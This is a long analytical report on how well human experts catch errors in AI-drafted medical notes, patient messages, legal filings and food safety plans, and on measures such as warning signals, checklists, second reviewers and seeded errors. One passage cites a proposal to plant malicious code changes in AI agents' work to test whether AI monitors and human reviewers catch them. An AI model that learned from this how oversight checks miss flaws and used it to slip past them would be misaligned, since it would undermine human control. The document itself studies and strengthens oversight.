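Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, but they had advantages that few reviewers of AI advice have. Correcting the text was their whole job, and they could compare it with a recording of the doctor's dictation. The raw text also averaged 38 errors per note, so nobody would have been tempted to trust it. Many of the errors were absurd, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry".

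The doctors who signed the notes were more like expert reviewers, because they had other work to do and received a clean document from someone they had reason to trust. They reduced the remaining significant errors from 41 to 21, or by about half. Those 41 errors were probably harder to catch, since a transcriptionist had already missed them. The doctors' rate is still closer to the results with planted errors than to the transcriptionists' 91%.

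Reviewers can miss an error when the remaining text looks normal. In one case, a doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. That left a normal instruction to take an opioid every four hours.

Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. When two annotators in the study independently marked up the same notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other had found. However, most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor.

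*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference to AI-generated notes. That claim goes further than the result supports, because newer systems summarise the audio of a whole consultation and so have to leave some of it out. In the studies the paper reviews, such systems invented about 1.5% of the sentences in their notes and omitted relevant content from about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcript. Simulation studies suggest that clinicians find the omissions particularly hard to spot.

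The reviewer may also have nothing to compare the summary with, because some products don't keep the recording. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but the reviewer loses access to the recording, which is probably what helped the transcriptionists most.

### Records of unused drafts

Clinicians leave most AI-drafted messages unused, which might suggest that they are careful. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises three pilots in working health systems, in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the pilot with 17.5% use, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being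 sent.

These records are evidence against the idea that clinicians send whatever the AI system writes. The physicians in Biro's study sent 35% to 45% of faulty drafts unedited, compared with 2.6% in the pilot. Outside an experiment, doctors can write their own replies, and most do.

But reviewers may leave a draft unused for many reasons besides finding an error. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a New York health system, where overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Nobody had rejected those drafts for being wrong, and some messages may not have needed a reply, such as a patient's thank-you note.

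Counting unanswered messages can also make doctors' use of AI drafts look much lower than it is. Suppose an AI system drafts replies to 100 messages, 80 of which need no answer. If a doctor answers the other 20 and uses the AI draft for 12 of them, she has used 12% of the drafts but relied on AI for 60% of her replies.

Style also affects whether professionals use a draft. In the New York records, they preferred short drafts with plenty of information, and better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. Hu and colleagues report that physicians in another pilot complained that the drafts were overly nice and too focused on booking a visit. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) covers a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context. A doctor who rejects a draft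 for missing context has at least judged its content, but she may have noticed a missing detail and not a dangerous error.

If doctors choose drafts mainly for how well they are written, a polished draft with a dangerous error is more likely to reach the patient than a clumsy but correct one. Hu and colleagues reviewed a study of simulated cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. To learn whether clinicians had stopped such drafts, a health system would have to compare the error rates in the drafts they used and the ones they discarded.

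### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide the clearest evidence from real work that professionals sometimes don't check AI output at all. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material, mostly citations to cases that do not exist. By 23 November 2026, it held 2,334 cases from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

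Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, who are not expert reviewers. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Lawyers had a professional duty to check their filings long before California wrote its new rule on citations.

An invented case is probably the easiest legal error to catch, because a lawyer who looks up the citation in a free public database will find that the case doesn't exist. A lawyer who files one almost certainly never tried to read it, whereas the physicians in Biro's study may have read the message about the sick child carefully and still failed to think of ketoacidosis.

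The database therefore shows that nominal review happens, even among professionals whom a judge can punish for it, but it can't show how often. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons the count is too low: many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention every one they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online.

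The number of AI-assisted filings, which is needed to calculate a failure rate, is also unknown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. If use is nearly that common elsewhere, a few thousand known cases would be a tiny share of AI-assisted filings. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. But an AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints depending on its settings, so any estimate of the number of AI-assisted filings is rough.

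Even an exact total would not give the detection rate, because the invented citations that lawyers catch and delete before filing leave no public trace.

New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools, which would reduce the count even if lawyers checked no more than before. Cases involving lawyers may not have fallen, however. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 361 US entries involving lawyers from the start of 2026 to early October, up from 207 in all of 2025.

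As invented cases become rarer, the errors that remain will be harder to find. Hicks cites research in which the strongest AI models sometimes gave up points their client did not need to concede, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. An automatic lookup would find nothing wrong with such a brief because all the cases in it exist.

### Insurance denials signed in bulk

Nominal review can also be company policy. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, in an investigation with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

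The software behind this flagged any claim that did not match Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. It was not AI in the current sense. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, the time Martin has for a food safety procedure, they would take 15,000 hours. The company saved nearly all of that time and still had a doctor's signature on every denial.

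One of the patients, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and overturned the refusal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews happened after patients had received care, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. ProPublica's figures come from internal company records, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong. They also provide little evidence about complacency, because complacency is a gradual loss of attention, and someone who signs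 50 denials in ten seconds was never given anything to pay attention to.

### Does AI with a reviewer beat AI alone?

Because reviewers can also spoil good answers, the detection rate alone does not show whether AI output is better with review than without it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI system at the task, but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better.

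That analysis is now mainly of historical interest because AI systems have improved so much since the experiments it covers. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor, adds new studies as they appear, and its latest run covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people working alone. But people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

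The comparison with people alone matters most to a doctor deciding whether to use AI, but a company deciding whether to pay for a reviewer should care more about the comparison with AI alone. That comparison is less favourable when the AI system is better than the person. Neither analysis shows conclusively how well expert review works, because both cover many kinds of collaboration. A company may also not know in advance whether the person or the AI system will be better at a new task.

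Trials with doctors have found similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six difficult cases and let half of the physicians use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

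The physicians who had the model therefore gained almost nothing from a system that outperformed them. But they had to decide when to consult it and what to ask, not review its answers, so part of the loss may have come from poor questions rather than from rejecting good advice.

Results depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions during live conversations with simulated patients and found a sign of overreliance. It argues that the benefit may depend on both the quality of the model and how its suggestions fit into the physician's reasoning.

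The g-AMIE study is closer to pre-release review than any of these because its physicians edited finished drafts. Their edits made the list of diagnoses worse more often than better. Together with the two meta-analyses, this single experiment casts doubt on whether a reviewer raises average accuracy when the AI system already does the task better than she does.

Reviewers can lower overall accuracy by spoiling even a small share of correct drafts. If an AI system is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer catches a third of the wrong drafts, as the physicians in Biro's study did, she raises accuracy only if she spoils fewer than about one correct draft in 150. But average accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a doctor who catches one case of ketoacidosis and introduces three harmless errors has done more good than harm. None of these comparisons weighted errors by how much harm they could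 cause.

### Food safety reviewers

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial in food safety, planting errors in AI-drafted food safety plans and counting how many a working PCQI finds. The FSA Science Council's call for behavioural research suggests that the gap is well known.

Findings from medicine are reasonable evidence that food safety reviewers would miss errors too, because the problem isn't limited to doctors. The education experts missed more than half of the planted errors, and hundreds of lawyers filed citations they can't have opened. The medical findings are much weaker evidence of how many errors food safety reviewers would miss, because the work differs in ways that could raise or lower the rate.

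A PCQI has some advantages over a doctor answering messages. She may have days to review a plan and can walk around the plant. She can check some statements against a source as good as the transcriptionists' recording, such as the Food Code for cooling limits or the recipe for sesame. The first weeks of temperature logs may also reveal a cooling step that does not work.

A reviewer is more likely to miss an error in a longer document. A message to a patient contains a few sentences, whereas a food safety plan can contain hundreds of separate statements. If a plan has three dangerous errors and she has a one-in-three chance of catching each, she will catch all three in only one of 27 such plans. Even with a 90% chance of catching each error, she would miss at least one in about 27% of such plans.

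A trial would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could put three errors (the swapped cooling times, the missing sesame and the indoor bait stations) into a draft plan for a real plant, then give PCQIs the draft, the plant's recipes and a chance to visit. If the medical results are any guide, more reviewers would find the swapped times than the missing sesame, so the researchers should report a separate detection rate for each error.

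## What makes expert review more reliable?

The remedy with the most direct evidence is a warning signal beside the AI system's advice, which raised physicians' scores by about eight percentage points in a 2026 trial with planted errors. The evidence for having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI system's answer is mixed. Support for the other measures comes mostly from different kinds of work, such as checking computer code or screening airport baggage. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures on people who review food safety documents.

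### Warning signals beside the advice

Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial showed that training alone is not enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice was wrong. In the follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

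The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating and traffic light for each case. According to the trial's registry record, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if all three models were fully confident.

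The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or large. The score covers all six cases and gives credit for reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so it is not a detection rate. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped.

The trial's abstract doesn't report separate results for cases where the light was misleading, although these matter most for safety. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If the three models rate a wrong recommendation at 60%, 90% and 95%, the average is about 82% and the light is red. If all three make the same mistake and rate it at 98%, the light is orange, the same as for much of the sound advice. GPT-5.1 was rating its own advice, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

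Research on mammograms suggests that false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a study in which radiologists coped well when AI wrongly flagged a suspicious area, but could search less thoroughly and miss a cancer when it flagged nothing. Making the software flag more areas might help, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that more prompts meant longer reading times. The researchers wanted developers to reduce missed findings without adding prompts.

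Rating each draft with a traffic light takes only a few extra model calls. The larger burden is the time the reviewer spends on red drafts that turn out to be fine. If most drafts are red, she will probably stop paying attention to the colour.

### Judging before seeing the AI system's answer

A reviewer can record her own judgment before she opens the AI draft, so that the draft can't narrow what she considers and she has something to compare it with. This could matter because wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI.

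"Cognitive forcing functions" are methods that interrupt automatic acceptance. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But three such methods failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI system's analysis before and after they gave their own. Seventy US physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Of these, 27 saw the system's analysis first. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis and could then revise. The system could also show each physician a comparison of the two sets of answers.

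Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI system went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% before they had any AI help. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI system went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This result is evidence against judging first only where the AI system is usually right. The study included no planted errors, and the system alone scored higher than the unaided physicians, so physicians generally gained by following it. If the advice had been wrong, judging first might have helped. A company therefore needs to know roughly how good its system is to tell whether judging first will help.

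The physicians were still willing to change their answers after committing to them. After they read the AI analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen physicians entered only the required text and never discussed a case further with the system, yet all of them changed something in their answers.

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI system, although it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had not. A food company that uses this method should therefore keep the reviewer's notes from the AI system until the draft is finished. Otherwise the draft may match her notes simply because the system has read them.

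Judging first took the physicians about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. In food safety, judging first would take much longer. A reviewer who wrote a full hazard analysis before opening the draft would lose most of the time that AI saves. She could instead judge beforehand only the points where an omission would be dangerous, such as which allergens a recipe contains.

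People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that reduced overreliance most were often ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer with a long queue may type anything into the box to unlock the draft.

### Sources beside each claim

A reviewer can check the cooling times in a draft in seconds if the software shows the relevant sentence of the Food Code next to them. The evidence suggests that this ease matters. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI system's answer took less effort than doing the task without it.

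An AI system's explanation of its reasoning often does not make review more reliable, because the reviewer still has to check whether the reasoning is true. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

A citation without the text can mislead in the same way. If the screen had shown the text of the federal rule that the faulty pest control programme cited, a reviewer could have seen at once that the rule did not mention bait stations. Software should copy the passage from the original document, because a language model that retypes it may change a number.

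Someone has to choose the source documents and replace them when the rules change. Showing sources also does little to help reviewers catch omissions, such as a missing allergen, because there is no claim to cite a source for.

### Checklists for omissions

A checklist makes the reviewer look for what should be in the document, whether or not the draft mentions it. For an allergen statement, the checklist could list the nine major allergens under US law: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and sesame. Next to each, the reviewer would enter the ingredient that contains it or write "none". If the draft omits the sesame in a tahini sauce, the reviewer must still check the recipe to fill in the sesame row.

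Medicine and aviation have long used checklists to slow down hasty decisions. Checklists may also help experts review AI-written advice, since readers in the mammography study searched less where the AI system flagged nothing. But the study did not test a checklist, so this benefit is still a reasonable guess.

Checklists are easy to misuse because a reviewer can tick nine boxes in ten seconds without checking the draft. Having to name the ingredient makes this harder but not impossible. A checklist also covers only what its author thought of, so if the AI system that wrote the draft also writes the checklist, it may leave the same thing out of both.

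### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers would each catch 70% of errors alone, but the second catches only 30% of the errors the first missed. Together they catch 79%, compared with 91% if their misses were unrelated.

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that she catches errors the first reviewer missed. She should reach her verdict before she sees his, and ideally she should have different expertise. For example, a sanitation supervisor may notice that a kettle's valve traps food, while a microbiologist may notice that the cooling limit is wrong. A second expert doubles the labour cost, so a company might use one only for sections where an error could kill someone.

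A second AI model is a much cheaper reviewer than a human expert. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Together, two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a top model from another developer raised the total to 56.7%.

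The improvement may have come from the second model's ability rather than its independence. Two reviews by the outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheap outside model did no better than the original one. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of errors, although newer models may do better.

Adding more AI checkers helps less than you might expect because they often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well language models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

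The paper converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. For the three models, *ρ* was 0.56, so they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

If two models are each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.64% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%. The second model would then repeat about 60% of the first model's errors, so its agreement would be weak evidence that an answer was right.

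Choosing models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

Adding weaker models to a group can help, but the most independent group is not always the most accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. A group of only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%.

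The traffic light in Qazi's trial has the same weakness because it averages the outputs of three language models. Human reviewers may share blind spots too, especially if they took the same course or learned from the same manager.

### Automated checks of fixed facts

Ordinary software can check some facts without using a language model, so it does not repeat the model's mistakes. One of Everett's physicians noticed that the AI system had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the US fever threshold of 100.4°F (38°C). When the physician objected, the system's reply acknowledged the error. A simple rule comparing the two numbers would have caught the mistake every time, even if the physician had been tired.

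Similar rules could compare cooling times with the Food Code, match a recipe's ingredients to a table of allergens, and look up whether a cited case exists. They are easy to run but take work to build and maintain. An allergen table has to record that tahini contains sesame and that casein comes from milk. Sesame became a major allergen under US law only in 2023, so a table from 2022 might not flag a tahini sauce.

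The software also can't check information it hasn't been given. A supplier's "seasoning blend" could contain almost anything, so the rule should stop the draft and prompt for the specification. A citation lookup can't show that a real case supports the argument.

A row of green ticks may lead the reviewer to assume the whole document has passed, so the screen should list what the software did not check as clearly as what it did.

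Trials of automated checks in real care are at an early stage. *ANCHOR (Auditable Navigation of Clinical Hazards With Oversight and Reasoning)* is a planned trial of 240 patients in three US states that will test a verification layer for clinical AI. It had not started recruiting by May 2026.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a company places among real cases to see whether reviewers are checking. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spotted the threat and gives immediate feedback.

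*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that threat image projection is used to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback that real work hardly ever provides, and measure how well each person does. Under EU rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

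Seeding drafts with deliberate errors could help because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports lower detection when targets appear in 2% of images than in 50%. People also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, because they become less willing to report one. Seeding may therefore lead a food safety reviewer to catch more errors but also to change more drafts that were already correct, so a company has to count both.

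It is less certain whether planted threats make screeners better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airports have used the system mainly for training and monitoring, and treats whether it directly improves detection as a separate question.

Detection rates from seeded errors can also overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of the planted threats. But experienced screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Such threats are probably easier to spot than real ones. The rates are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted threats also do better in certification tests.

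A company that reviews AI-written food safety procedures could adapt the method as follows:

1. Take drafts that experts have already checked thoroughly against the recipes and the plant.
2. Put one error in each, copied where possible from mistakes the AI system has really made. Include omissions as well as wrong numbers.
3. Mix these drafts into the normal queue, and have the software block their release whatever the reviewer decides.
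4. Tell the reviewer the result as soon as she has finished with the draft.
5. Record whether she noticed the error and whether her correction was adequate.

The block on release is essential, because a planted error that reached a kitchen could poison someone. Reviewers should also know that the company plants errors, but not when. Secret tests could damage their trust in the company, and a reviewer who expects an occasional planted error has a reason to keep looking.

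Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors. Her estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If her true rate were 46%, she would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 14 or more, and if it were 88%, she would have about the same chance of catching 14 or fewer. A company therefore can't tell from this result whether she misses about 12% of errors or about 54%.

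More seeded errors would narrow the range. For a reviewer who caught 140 of 200, it would be about 63% to 76%. But a reviewer who handles 20 real drafts a day, with one seeded error for every 50 drafts, needs ten weeks to see 20 seeded errors and about two years to see 200. A company will get a useful figure much sooner for a whole team than for one person.

The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors a reviewer missed. Suppose the same reviewer corrected 35 real errors during those ten weeks. If that was 70% of the total, there were about 50 errors and she missed 15. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of about 5 to 40 missed errors. The calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the seeded errors are too obvious, she probably missed more real errors than estimated.

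The override logs proposed for food businesses can't provide this estimate on their own. A company that uses staged release could also require a minimum detection rate before counting reviewers' approvals as evidence that the AI system is safe.

Seeded errors can test the whole process, not just the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as malicious code changes, throughout their AI agents' work and report the share that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers caught. A food company could likewise seed errors before the automated checks run and count how many get past both the checks and the reviewer.

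### Workload limits and practice without AI

Reviewers get tired, and threat image projection has helped researchers measure how quickly. In a study described in a CASRA newsletter (2018), airport screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. It dropped by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on.

Reading a food safety plan is slower and more varied than screening bags, so ten minutes would be a poor limit for a PCQI. A company could find a better limit by tracking how many seeded errors its reviewers catch as a shift goes on. If they caught 75 of 100 in the first two hours but only 40 of 100 in the fifth, the company would have good reason to stop reviews after four hours.

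A limit on review work requires a larger team or a slower service. It can fail if managers fill the freed time with other demanding work, or if reviewers rush to finish their quota early.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the habit of searching. For instance, each PCQI might write one hazard analysis in 20 from scratch. The evidence that this works is indirect. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting decline after doctors stopped using AI, which suggests that any lost habit may return, but it did not test occasional practice among people who otherwise keep using AI.

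Writing a whole analysis takes hours, but besides giving the reviewer practice, it lets the company compare the result with an AI draft for the same product and see what each left out. If managers choose only simple products for practice, the reviewer will learn little, and the comparison will make both the reviewer and the AI look better than they are.

### An allergen procedure from draft to approval

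In an invented example, a small US plant makes a tahini sauce and a tomato sauce in the same kettle and asks an AI system for an allergen control procedure. The draft is well written, but it leaves sesame off the list of allergens, requires only a hot-water rinse between the two sauces, and omits rework, the leftover sauce that staff stir into the next day's batch. Because the US rule does not require validation of allergen controls, review may be the last chance to find these faults before production.

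The plant first gives the AI system its recipes, supplier specifications, labels and production schedule. While the system writes its draft, the PCQI walks along the line and makes her own list of allergens and places where one sauce could contaminate another. She finishes the list before opening the draft and does not share it with the AI system.

Software then compares the draft with the recipes, and a model from another developer rates each section. The PCQI opens the draft with the sources and warnings beside it, compares the draft with her list, and works through a checklist that includes rework, shared tools and label changes. The sanitation supervisor separately reviews the cleaning section, because a mistake there could contaminate every batch of tomato sauce.

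| Step | What it could catch here | Where it has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| PCQI lists allergens and risks before seeing the draft | Missing sesame; rework, if she sees staff reuse the sauce | Other fields only: diagnosis and other decisions, with mixed results |
| Software compares ingredients with an allergen table | Missing sesame, if the table includes tahini | No trial of its effect on reviewers |
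| Another AI model gives each section a warning colour | The inadequate rinse, unless the models share the mistake | Other fields only: physicians, with a moderate benefit |
| Source text appears beside each claim | A rinse that the cited source does not support | Other fields only: studies of explanations, with a benefit when checking was easy |
| PCQI completes a checklist | Missing sesame and rework | No trial with AI drafts |
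| Sanitation supervisor reviews the cleaning section | The inadequate rinse | Other fields only: AI reviewers of code and documents, not human experts |
| Company seeds errors in other drafts in her queue | Nothing in this draft, but it shows how much her approval is worth | Other fields only: airport baggage screening |

The PCQI adds sesame, bans using leftover tahini sauce in other products, and replaces the rinse with a full wash. She also has staff swab the kettle after the first few washes and test for sesame, since nobody can tell from a document whether a wash removes an oily paste from a valve. If the tests find no sesame, she approves the procedure and the owner signs the revised food safety plan. Otherwise, the plant makes the two sauces in separate kettles until it finds a wash that works.
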